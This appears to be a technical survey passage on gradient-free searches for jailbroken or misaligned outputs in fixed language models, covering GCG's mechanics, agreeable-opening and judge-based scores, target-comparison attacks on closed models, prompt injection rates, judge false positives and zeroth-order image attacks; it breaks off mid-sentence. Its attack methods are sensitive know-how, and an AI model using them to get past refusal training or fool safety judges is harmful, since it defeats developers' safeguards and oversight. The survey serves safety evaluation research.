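# Gradient-free search for misaligned behavior in fixed AI models

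## Fixed models, access levels and the gradient baseline

Gradient-free search for misaligned behavior tests a trained AI model by searching for inputs that make it depart from what its developer intended. The tester tries an input, scores the model's output, and uses the scores to choose the next inputs. The model is called fixed because its weights (the numbers set by training) don't change during the search. The search methods come from general optimization and include random local search, genetic algorithms and evolution strategies. None of them needs derivatives computed through the model. Most published work of this kind concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and much of it includes a comparison with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that does use derivatives.

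### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model that appears in many of these experiments, has 32,000 of them. Given the tokens so far, $x_{1:n}$, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. These numbers are its output probabilities, and logits are the raw scores behind them. To write an answer, the software around the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a longer continuation is then a product:

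$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Anyone who can read the model's output probabilities can calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer without sampling that answer. A search can use this probability to tell which inputs are close to succeeding, even when the model would refuse all of them.

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. These vectors can vary continuously, but a user can't type a token halfway between two words. A researcher who runs the model on their own machine can skip the lookup and insert any vectors they choose. This kind of input is called a soft prompt, and it need not correspond to any text.

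After the main training on large amounts of text, developers usually train a chat model further to refuse harmful requests. This is called refusal training, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give an answer it would otherwise have refused. Misaligned behavior is a broader category, but most of the experiments use jailbreaks, probably because the developer's intention is clear, the model refuses the plain request, and it is fairly easy to see when it stops refusing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) also use "alignment" in the narrow sense of refusing harmful requests in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG. They expect their results to carry over to other alignment goals, but their experiments did not test this.

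### Why leave the weights alone

Someone with access to a model's weights can get bad behavior out of it more quickly by training it further. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and restored the knowledge within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Their attacks on weights and internal activations also took less computation than the leading attacks on inputs.

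One reason to search inputs anyway is that users of a model behind a company's interface can usually control only its inputs. Another is that it is easier to tell where a behavior came from when the weights are fixed. *Emergent misalignment* is the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave across many unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that an ordinary safety test of a fine-tuned model doesn't distinguish between what the model did before, what the new training taught it directly, and what emerged beyond that. This confusion can't arise with fixed weights, because any behavior the search finds is one the model could already produce.

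The drawback is that a failed search proves little. There are more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so the worst behavior a search finds is only a lower bound on the model's worst behavior. That bound can be loose. One of the unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested answered 26 percent of multiple-choice biology questions correctly, about what guessing would give. The best of five input attacks raised this to 28 percent, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. A tester with only the input attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering is therefore the more realistic test for a model whose weights anyone can download. Che and colleagues also recommend it for closed models, as a cautious estimate of what input attacks not yet invented might achieve.

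Soft prompts fall between the two approaches. Che and colleagues classify them as tampering, as does *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of tampering attacks. The benchmark's soft-prompt attack requires roughly seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack, but it leaves the weights unchanged. If unchanged weights are the criterion, a soft prompt is still an input to a fixed model, even though no user could type it.

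### Three levels of access

The search methods available depend on what the searcher can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses and broke all of them, fully or substantially. It distinguishes three levels of access, which the table lists under shorter names.

| Access | What the searcher sees | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights, internal states, and gradients of any value in the model | GCG and other gradient methods, plus everything below |
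| Score | Output probabilities or logits for all tokens, and optionally the text | Any search that scores an input by the probability of a chosen continuation, plus everything below |
| Text-only | The generated text | Searches that rely on a judge (a classifier or another language model) to score the answer; attacks by hand |

Nasr and colleagues sort attacks into four families. Gradient methods need at least partial white-box access. Search methods, such as genetic algorithms, can use any score the searcher can obtain, including a judge's rating of the finished text. In reinforcement learning, the searcher trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it when they work. The attacker model's weights change, while the target stays fixed. Human attackers, the fourth family, need only a text box. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable on language models and generally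 recommend the other three.

These levels mostly describe what comes out of the model. An interface can separately restrict what goes in. For example, a search over soft prompts may need only a score back, but it can't be run through an interface that accepts only text.

"Gradient-free" describes a search method, while "black-box" describes the searcher's access to the model, so a gradient-free method can also be used on a model whose weights the searcher has. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into white-box methods, which use gradients, and black-box methods, which have neither gradients nor loss values, and describes the latter as not explicitly optimizing over tokens. This division omits the middle row of the table, where a searcher has no gradients but can still compute the loss exactly. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference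 in Large Language Models* (2026) more usefully counts any attack that uses gradients or output logits as optimization-based.

### One step of GCG

GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix, 20 tokens long by default, which it changes one token at a time. Its loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability that the model begins its answer with a particular agreeable opening. Lowering the loss makes the model more likely to start by complying, in the hope that it will then continue to comply.

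The ideal step would be to try every possible single-token change and keep the best. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 that comes to 640,000 trial runs for one step, which nobody can afford. GCG gets by with an estimate. Looking up an embedding gives the same result as multiplying the embedding table by a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one at the chosen token's place. Multiplication has a derivative where a lookup has none. One backward pass, the computation that carries derivatives from the loss back to the input, therefore yields a predicted effect for every token at every position. Write $w_{\text{old}}$ for the embedding of the token now at position $r$, $w_{\text{new}}$ for the embedding of a candidate to replace it, and $g_r$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The predicted change in the loss is then

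$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\;\approx\;g_r\cdot(w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}})$$

The rest of the step goes like this:

1. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most promising predictions. For a 20-token suffix this makes a pool of 5,120 possible substitutions.
2. Draw 512 substitutions from the pool at random, without regard to how they ranked.
3. Run the model forward on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute the true loss.
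4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again from there.

In Zou and colleagues' published version, the winning candidate replaces the current suffix even if the current one was better, so the loss can rise between steps. The standard run has 500 steps, which require 500 backward passes and 500 × 512 = 256,000 forward evaluations for one 20-token suffix. Each evaluation counts as a query, meaning one candidate input tried on the target model, whether or not the model writes a full answer.

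GCG was a large advance in 2023. Zou and colleagues asked each method to make a model output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded for 88 percent of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57 percent on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open chat models of the time. Two earlier methods that optimize a continuous stand-in for the tokens succeeded for none. A third, AutoPrompt, reached 25 percent on Vicuna and 3 percent on Llama. AutoPrompt uses the same gradient and the same number of trial runs as GCG, but it picks a single position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its trials over the whole suffix. The choice of which candidates to test therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two methods on Vicuna.

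GCG is still the usual reference point. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents design new attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 methods. Most of these methods descend from GCG, and some are gradient-free. Li and colleagues report good results with an eighth of the original budget.

### How much of GCG is gradient

GCG uses a gradient only to build its shortlist. It then tries candidates, compares their scores and keeps the best. This selection is gradient-free and takes up nearly all of the 256,000 evaluations. Three papers provide evidence on what the gradient contributes.

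Li and colleagues compared the predicted ranking of substitutions with the true one over 640 samples and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect. Their explanation is that the formula above is a linear approximation, which works well for small moves, and replacing one token with another is often a large move. The figure covers only tokens that had already made the shortlist, so a gradient could be useless for ordering its top 256 and still do well at separating them from the other 31,744.

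Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, ran GCG on a different task, finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of the small open model Gemma 2 2B. Within the shortlist of tokens that GCG selects by gradient, helpful substitutions were spread almost evenly across the ranks, though the biggest improvements clustered near the top. When they drew tokens from the entire vocabulary instead, the ranks the gradient favored held more of the improvements. These results suggest that the gradient is a weak filter but occasionally ranks a very good substitution near the top.

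*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient in GCG with a less accurate estimate and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. A linear formula computes the estimate from the model's internal state during an ordinary forward run. On 320 harmful requests, the attack success rate, the share of requests that yield an answer the judge counts as harmful, changed little: 50.9 percent with estimated gradients against 49.4 with real ones on Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 against 17.2 on Llama-2-7B, and 4.4 against 5.0 on the newer Qwen3-4B. These runs had 25 steps instead of 500, so the low figures don't show how well GCG performs at full strength. A single random suffix, without any search, succeeded 5.9 percent of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1 percent on Llama-2-7B.

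A rough shortlist is evidently good enough. The most important question for gradient-free search is whether a random shortlist would be good enough too. This experiment does not answer it because, as Ciosek and colleagues note, their random baseline removes the selection step as well as the gradient.

### Where gradient-free begins

A search is gradient-free if it uses only the values of a score and never derivatives computed through the model. A method's name is a poor guide to whether it is gradient-free, as evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) shows. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) introduced EPO for interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network respond to. EPO looks for prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron and also read like plausible text. Since nobody knows beforehand how much fluency to trade for activation, it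 keeps a population of eight prompts, each with its own weighting of the two. In every round, it generates 32 children from each prompt, each differing from its parent by one token, and then selects the highest-scoring of all 256 children under each weighting. After 300 rounds, the user has a range of prompts from readable to garbled.

EPO needs white-box access because it uses gradients to choose its mutations. It resembles a genetic algorithm without crossover, with a population that undergoes mutation and selection, but the mutations come from a shortlist of 512 tokens per position, built with the same one-hot gradient as GCG. Thompson and colleagues note that GCG is EPO with a population of one and no fluency term. The same loop would be gradient-free if it drew replacement tokens at random.

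Later versions mix gradient-based and gradient-free search even more. The version of EPO that Cardoso and colleagues tested takes half of its mutations from the gradient and the rest from insertions, deletions and the model's own next-token predictions. *ContextBench* (2025) adds variants in which a second model rewrites or fills in parts of the prompt. Any use of the gradient requires white-box access.

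Beam search, by contrast, is not called evolutionary but uses no gradients. BEAST, a beam search attack, builds a prompt from left to right. It extends each of its current candidates with tokens that the model considers likely, scores the results, keeps the best few and repeats. It needs only the model's output probabilities. In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison on 486 features, BEAST and EPO each beat the other on about half, while GCG beat EPO on 63 percent. This may be partly because EPO's population tends to fill up with near-copies of one prompt, whereas their GCG ran six separate searches and reported the best. The comparison also measured only activation and did not account for EPO's fluency.

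Ciosek and colleagues' guessed gradients are harder to classify. The attack itself uses only forward runs and a linear formula, with no backward pass. But they fitted that formula to 16,640 examples of real gradients from the same model, and it takes the model's internal state as input every time, so the method depends on derivatives through the model that were computed in advance. A zeroth-order estimate also produces an approximate gradient, but it does so by making small changes to the input and recording how the score changes, typically over hundreds or thousands of forward evaluations per example. It never uses a derivative of the model, so it counts as gradient-free.

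## The score that guides the search

Only the score guides a gradient-free search, so the search treats inputs with the same score alike and keeps a useless input if it scores well. The tester wants to know whether the model misbehaves, but nobody can read the thousands of answers that a search produces. Testers therefore use a proxy objective, which is something a program can measure in place of the behavior. Published searches mostly use five kinds of proxy objective.

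| Score | What the searcher measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an agreeable opening | How likely the model is to start its answer with chosen words | Score |
| Similarity to a target text | How close the answer comes to a target text once a separate network has turned both into vectors | Text-only |
| Judge's rating | How harmful the judge rates the finished answer | Text-only, plus a judge |
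| The target's own comparison | Which of two candidate inputs the target model picks as closer to the goal | Text-only |
| Yes or no | Whether the answer avoids refusal phrases, or passes a judge | Text-only |

### The probability of an agreeable opening

GCG's loss also works for gradient-free searches, because computing its value takes only a forward run. Written out for an input $x_{1:n}$ and a target opening $x^{\star}$ of $H$ tokens, this negative log-likelihood is

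$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(x^{\star}_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

The loss responds to almost any change in the input. If a new token raises the probability of the opening from one in a billion to one in ten million, the loss falls by 4.6.

Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete harmful answer as the target because a request has many possible answers, and the model may assign a low probability to any particular one. A one-token target, such as "Sure", is too broad, because an instruction in the suffix to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. Their target therefore repeats the request, as in "Sure, here is how to" followed by the requested task.

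### Agreeing and then not answering

This score relies on the model continuing as it began, which it often doesn't do. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe a GCG suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model, a more than 60 percent chance of producing the target opening, which was close to ideal as measured by the loss. The model then finished the answer harmlessly, in a way they describe as almost mocking the attacker.

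The reason is visible in the probability itself, which is a sum over every way the answer could continue:

$$p(y_{\text{open}}\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(y_{\text{open}}\,c\mid x)$$

Some continuations $c$ are harmful, and others are refusals, jokes or an early stop. A search can increase the total through any of them.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by running 800 GCG attacks on four models and labeling the answers by hand. They counted only complete, on-topic and realistic answers as successes. As the loss fell, flat refusals became rarer, but incomplete and off-target answers took their place, and more than 80 percent of attempts still failed. In one example, a model asked about planting a bomb began as instructed and then gave gardening advice. Llama-2 and Gemma-2 each resisted about 90 percent of the attacks. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while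 Gemma-2 almost always began to answer but then gave nothing useful.

Zhu and colleagues also wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves, which brings the loss to zero. The success rate was still not much higher, so a better optimizer could not have fixed it.

The fixed wording also makes the search harder when the model rarely uses it. Llama-3 tends to begin with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so part of the search goes toward changing its first word. When Zhu and colleagues chose openings for each model that it was likely to produce and that led to full answers, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16 to 70 percent with the same search algorithm.

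The opening's probability can still guide a search out of flat refusal, but it is little help in telling which of the remaining candidates work. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) plots the loss for successful and failed suffixes on Vicuna-13B. Suffixes with a high loss generally failed, but at low losses the successful and failed suffixes overlapped heavily.

### Scoring the finished answer

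With text-only access, the searcher can't compute this loss at all. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, replaced it with a similarity score. Their genetic algorithm looks for one suffix $s$ that works on many requests. For each request $u_i$, the model writes an answer, and an embedder $E$, a separate network that maps text to a vector, processes both this answer and a target text $t_i$. The fitness of the suffix is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

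$$F(s)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\cos\big(E(\mathrm{LLM}(u_i\,s)),\;E(t_i)\big)$$

The 50 requests are a new random sample each time, which saves queries but adds noise, because a suffix can score well when the sample happens to contain easy requests. The choice of embedder made little difference. Across three embedders, the average success rate on held-out requests was 94 to 96 percent for Vicuna-7B and 98 to 99 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the rates were 0.6 and 16.3 percent, respectively.

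These rates overstate how well the method works. The target text was again an agreeable opening, and Lapid and colleagues had instructed the models to use that opening whenever they knew the answer. An attack counted as a success if the answer started with the opening and contained none of a short list of refusal phrases. The paper presents as a success one answer to a request about poisoning a water supply, though that answer turns into advice on crop pests. The method makes the proxy usable with text-only access, but the proxy is no closer to the goal.

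A judge that reads the whole answer comes closer to the goal. Geisler and colleagues combined one with output probabilities. Their search collects up to four answers $y^{(i)}$: the target opening, a random sample, the model's most likely answer, and the likeliest harmful answer found so far. The judge gives each a harmfulness rating $R_i$ between 0 and 1, and the loss for an input $x$ is, in its basic form,

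$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big]\log p(y^{(i)}\mid x)$$

Lowering this loss makes answers with above-average ratings more likely and the others less likely. The target of the search therefore changes as the search uncovers harmful answers the model is likely to give. With this loss, GCG's success rate rose from 35 to 73 percent on Llama 3 8B and from 32 to 56 percent on Llama 2 7B.

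A side experiment by Geisler and colleagues bears on whether a search needs the gradient to build its shortlist, which Ciosek and colleagues' experiment left open. On Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues separately varied how GCG proposes token changes and how it selects the winner. Random proposals did worse than gradient-based ones under either selection rule, but random proposals with the judge-based loss beat standard GCG by a large margin. A better score can therefore more than make up for losing the gradient. However, the comparison covered only 50 requests, and they used the same judge to guide the search and count the successes.

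### Asking the target which input is better

Using a judge to score outputs adds a second model, whose scores may not match the target's behavior. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gets its score from the target itself, using only the target's text output.

Asking the model to compare two inputs works much better than asking it to score each one. Zhang and colleagues gradually altered an image of a dog and asked the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B at each step how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that the image contained a dog. Nearly all the replies were 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to register a small improvement. When the model instead compared two versions of the image, it wrongly preferred the new one only when the two were nearly tied according to its true logits. It more often rejected a real improvement, but this only slows the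 search.

For jailbreaks, the method works as follows:

1. Add a suffix to the request.
2. Replace a randomly chosen stretch of the suffix with random tokens.
3. Show the target the old and new prompts and ask which is more likely to get a response that starts with "Sure". For GPT and Claude models, ask about their usual refusal openings instead.
4. Keep the new suffix if the target's choice favors it, and repeat. Submit the best prompt for real to see whether it works.

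Zhang and colleagues tried this on 50 harmful requests with at most 200 queries each, starting from hand-written templates adapted to each model. The table gives the attack success rates, as judged by two language models.

| Model | Template alone | Search using probabilities | Search using comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
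| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% |

The comparisons also worked for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is handling for someone else. On 56 test cases, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 23 to 75 percent, close to the 77 percent reached with probabilities. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, which doesn't reveal probabilities, it rose from 27 to 62 percent. Comparisons worked less well on images. With 1,000 queries, they made GPT-4o mini misread 51 percent of 57 images, compared with 88 percent when the search used true probabilities.

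The comparisons' contribution to the jailbreak result is less clear. Successful searches averaged only five queries on GPT-4.1 mini and six on GPT-4 Turbo, so a good template and a few random suffixes might account for a fair part of the result. A control that accepted new suffixes at random would help settle this, but the published tables don't include one. The Claude Sonnet 3.5 result is stronger evidence that the comparisons help, since the method reached 78 percent there even from a random suffix, in 28 queries on average. Comparisons make up for the missing probabilities, but they have the same proxy gap because the question put to the model in step 3 is still about opening words.

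Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at making comparisons. The three Qwen models fit this pattern on images, with success rising from 5 to 21 to 47 percent as size increases. The smallest picked the first image every time. But among the Claude models, the rate was higher for Haiku 3.5 (46 percent) than for the larger and newer Opus 4 (26 percent). The search gets no signal if a model refuses to compare, as GPT-4o mini consistently did for jailbreaks.

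### Flat scores

A yes-or-no score can't guide the search early on, when the model refuses every candidate and they all score zero. The search then amounts to random guessing, and if one change in 10,000 succeeds, finding it takes 10,000 tries on average. A graded score can reward an answer that partly shows the target behavior, so that several small improvements add up.

*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) uses such a score to learn which of 164 jailbreak strategies work on a target. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 10, and 7 or higher counts as success. The main part of the reward rises by 2 per rating point up to 4, by 6 per point from 4 to 7, and by 10 per point above 7. Smaller terms reward beating the previous best and penalize refusals. Answers that nearly succeed therefore influence which strategy the method tries next, which matters because it has only ten attempts per request.

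*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) also needs a numeric score from the judge instead of a verdict, but for a different reason. Its search explores answers while the model is still writing them, and a partial answer may not yet count as a jailbreak even if it is heading toward one. To save time, the method first screens out plain refusals with a faster check.

A score with a fine scale can still be flat, like the 1-to-100 ratings above. Geisler and colleagues found that their judge's ratings were almost always close to 0 or 1. They recovered some gradation by also rating the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer. Their loss was also flat when every answer got the same rating, because all the weights in the brackets were then zero. Adding a small constant to the average fixes this, so that when all the answers are equally harmless, the search moves away from all of them.

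Partial credit can also reward the wrong behavior. The evolutionary search in *Obscure but Effective* (2026) adds 20 points to a candidate's fitness if the answer contains no refusal words, and counts a total of 80 as success. An irrelevant answer without refusal words therefore gets the same 20 points as a harmful one.

### How a search exploits its judge

Every judge makes mistakes, and a search is good at finding them because it keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in ten. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten harmless answers 65 percent of the time, and at least one of fifty almost always. A search that stops at the first flagged answer would then report success even if the model never misbehaved.

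Judges' measured error rates are about this size on mixed sets of answers. The judge in *ATTCK-R* (2026) flagged 9.6 percent of the answers that people considered harmless and missed 14.8 percent of the harmful ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with expert labels 88 percent of the time and that GCG's own success check had a false positive rate of 23 percent. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labeled answers. The HarmBench classifier, which was trained for this task, caught 97 percent of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The other three judges, all small general-purpose models, caught only 6 to 65 percent of the harmful answers, though two of them raised fewer false alarms. A judge that misses this many harmful answers would give nearly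 the same score throughout a search.

The answers that a search selects are harder to judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks, all of which an automated judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The human labels agreed with StrongREJECT in only 1,437 cases, or 22 percent. (The paper prints 78 percent beside that count, but 1,437 of 6,642 is 22 percent.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. This is a harsh test because it leaves out the plain refusals that judges handle well. But a search also selects the answers that its judge flags, so these error rates are closer to the ones that affect its results.

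Schwinn and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. Best-of-N, an attack that makes random character-level changes to a request up to 10,000 times, produces false positives because it makes so many attempts. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after correction for the judge's errors. Geisler and colleagues' method includes the judge's score in the loss, so the search can move toward answers the judge overrates. On the answers this method obtained from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge not used in the search did no better than chance, at any threshold, at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. Across the attacks Schwinn and colleagues followed, human ratings of harm stayed roughly level during optimization.

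### Checking the successes

One remedy is to count successes with a judge that the search never used, which catches errors peculiar to the first judge but not errors that both judges share. Schwinn and colleagues found that when all the other judges misread an answer, the remaining one usually did too, and that on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. All three standard judges that Zhu and colleagues tested made the same mistake on the gardening answer, which they rated unsafe.

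In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model on StrongREJECT's ratings while the target stayed fixed, so they had good reason to expect the attacker to exploit the judge. To guard against this, they raised the success threshold to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, rescored the results with the HarmBench classifier, and had one author label a sample of flagged answers without knowing which attack had produced them. The automated judge had overstated success rates by up to 213 percent. Their attack still beat the strongest alternative after correction.

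The correction starts from the judge's precision $\hat p$, the share of flagged answers that a person confirms. If request $z$ out of $B$ has $K_z$ flagged answers, the estimated success rate is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\Big[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}\Big]$$

At a precision of 22 percent, one flagged answer gives a 22 percent chance that the model really misbehaved, and ten give a 92 percent chance that it did so at least once. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. But the 92 percent figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If a search finds one kind of harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags, it may produce ten of that kind, and the tenth then adds almost no evidence.

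Human labels avoid this problem but depend on what the labelers count as harm. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the model's instructions would not have worked, while Zhu and colleagues required a complete and realistic answer. The same search can have quite different success rates under the two definitions, even if every label is correct.

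## Estimated gradients and evolution in continuous inputs

Images are vectors of numbers, like embeddings, so a search can change them by small amounts. A small change to the input usually changes a graded score a little, and that difference shows which direction lowers the score. Zeroth-order estimates, evolution strategies and differential evolution all rely on this. Researchers used these methods against image classifiers years before trying them on chat models.

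### A gradient from pairs of scores

Let $z$ be an input of $d$ numbers, $L(z)$ the score to be lowered, and $g$ its gradient at $z$. Instead of running a backward pass, a zeroth-order method picks a random direction $u$, takes a small step of size $\lambda$ forward and another backward, and scores both points. For a smooth score,

$$L(z\pm\lambda u)=L(z)\pm\lambda\,g\cdot u+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}u^\top Hu+O(\lambda^3)$$

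where $H$ contains the second derivatives. Subtracting one score from the other cancels $L(z)$ and the curvature term and leaves the slope along $u$. The two-point estimate multiplies this slope by the direction:

$$\hat g=\frac{L(z+\lambda u)-L(z-\lambda u)}{2\lambda}\,u\;\approx\;(g\cdot u)\,u$$

Moving a short way against $\hat g$ lowers the score, but one pair gives no information about the other $d-1$ directions.

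Suppose $u$ is uniform on the unit sphere. The estimate equals $uu^\top g$, so its average depends on the average of the matrix $uu^\top$. By symmetry, that average has zeros off the diagonal and equal entries on it. The diagonal entries of $uu^\top$ always sum to $|u|^2=1$, so each averages $1/d$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\approx\frac{g}{d}$$

On average, the estimate therefore points along the gradient but is too short by a factor of $d$, which a larger step size makes up for. If $u$ comes from a standard normal distribution instead, its squared length averages $d$ and the factor disappears.

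A single estimate can be far from the average. Take $|g|=1$ and average $m$ independent estimates. The component along $g$ is still about $1/d$. The squared length has $m$ terms averaging $1/d$ and $m(m-1)$ cross terms averaging $1/d^2$, all divided by $m^2$, which comes to $(m+d-1)/(md^2)$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then roughly

$$\frac{1/d}{\sqrt{(m+d-1)/(md^2)}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+d}}$$

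Each token embedding in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. With 100 pairs of evaluations, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is $\sqrt{100/4196}\approx0.15$, an angle of about 81 degrees. A single pair gives about 0.016.

Using more pairs per step improves the estimate but saves few, if any, queries. If curvature limits how far the search can safely step, progress per step is proportional to the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients, $m/(m+d)$. Each step uses $2m$ evaluations, so matching one exact gradient step takes about $2(m+d)$ evaluations. For $d=4{,}096$, that is 8,194 evaluations with one pair per step and 8,392 with a hundred. Measuring the slope along every coordinate separately would take 8,192. The main reason to use many pairs is that they can run in parallel.

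This calculation assumes that the score curves about equally in all directions. If it curves in only a few hundred directions, a random step can safely be longer, and the number of evaluations needed depends on that smaller number instead of $d$. This is probably why searches in very large spaces sometimes work.

If the step $\lambda$ is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the two scores. With a finite step, the estimate follows the slope of a smoothed score, which is the average of $L$ over a small neighborhood of $z$. This smoothed score can have a gradient even where $L$ jumps. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that a common one-sided version with normally distributed directions is identical to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent's only action in this case is to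 choose a point near $z$. Reinforcement learning methods for reducing noise, such as reusing scores from earlier steps, can therefore be used here.

### From image classifiers to multimodal models

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used these estimates to make image classifiers mislabel slightly altered pictures. They measured the slope for one pixel value at a time. The Inception-v3 classifier takes images of 268,203 values, so a full gradient would have taken 536,406 evaluations. To reduce this number, they updated only 128 values at a time, searched for a coarse 32×32 pattern of changes and enlarged it to fit the image, and, on the hardest images, concentrated on regions where earlier changes had been largest.

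On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, Chen and colleagues' attack changed the label every time. The gradient attack they based it on did too, but took 12 seconds per image instead of 3.4 minutes. On Inception-v3, their attack succeeded for 89 percent of 150 images, with changes about three times as large as the gradient attack needed. Making the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano was much harder. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million evaluations, and it failed when the search didn't start from a coarse pattern and refine it.

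In *Zer0-Jack*, Chen, Wang and Wei (2024) applied the two-point estimate to multimodal models, which read images together with text. They changed only the image and left the harmful request as it was. Their score was the probability that the model's reply would open agreeably, as in GCG. Since perturbing a whole 224×224 image at once gives a noisy estimate, they divided it into 49 patches of 32×32 pixels. The search estimated the gradient for one patch from a single pair of scores, updated that patch and moved on to the next.

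They tested 100 harmful requests, each paired with a random photograph, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Unmodified image | Gradient attack | Zer0-Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 11% | 93% | 95% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 1% | 91% | 90% |
| INF-MLLM1 (7B) | 1% | 86% | 88% |
| MiniGPT-4 (70B) | 13% | out of memory | 92% |

Estimated gradients did as well as real ones here, even though each pair gives a very poor estimate. Many images presumably work, so the search doesn't have to follow the gradient closely to reach one.

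Chen, Wang and Wei attribute part of the success to the patches, which reduce the number of dimensions per estimate to about 2 percent of the whole image's. But by the arithmetic above, the gain in accuracy should cancel out against the loss in coverage. Counting the three color channels, a patch has 3,072 numbers, so one pair has a cosine of about 0.018 with the patch's own gradient, compared with 0.0026 for the whole image. An average patch contains only a forty-ninth of the gradient's squared length, and so a seventh of its length, and a seventh of 0.018 is 0.0026. Patches also improved the gradient attack, which has no estimation error to reduce, so they seem to help because the search updates the image piece by piece.

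The success rate depended heavily on $\lambda$. On MiniGPT-4, it was 95 percent at $\lambda=0.0001$, 72 percent at ten times that value, and 62 percent at a tenth of it. At a hundredth of it, the rate was 11 percent, the same as for an unmodified image.

Chen, Wang and Wei also attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, which at the time revealed enough token probabilities to compute the loss. They added a jailbreak text from earlier work to make the search easier. The text alone succeeded on 30 percent of requests, the text with an ordinary image on 18 percent, and the text with an optimized image on 69 percent. The optimized image clearly contributed, but the result doesn't show that an image search would succeed on GPT-4o without the jailbreak text. They report that such a search would need far more iterations.

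### Moving a whole distribution

An evolution strategy samples candidates from a probability distribution and moves the distribution toward the better ones. The best-known version is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which also learns what shape the distribution should have. It draws each candidate as

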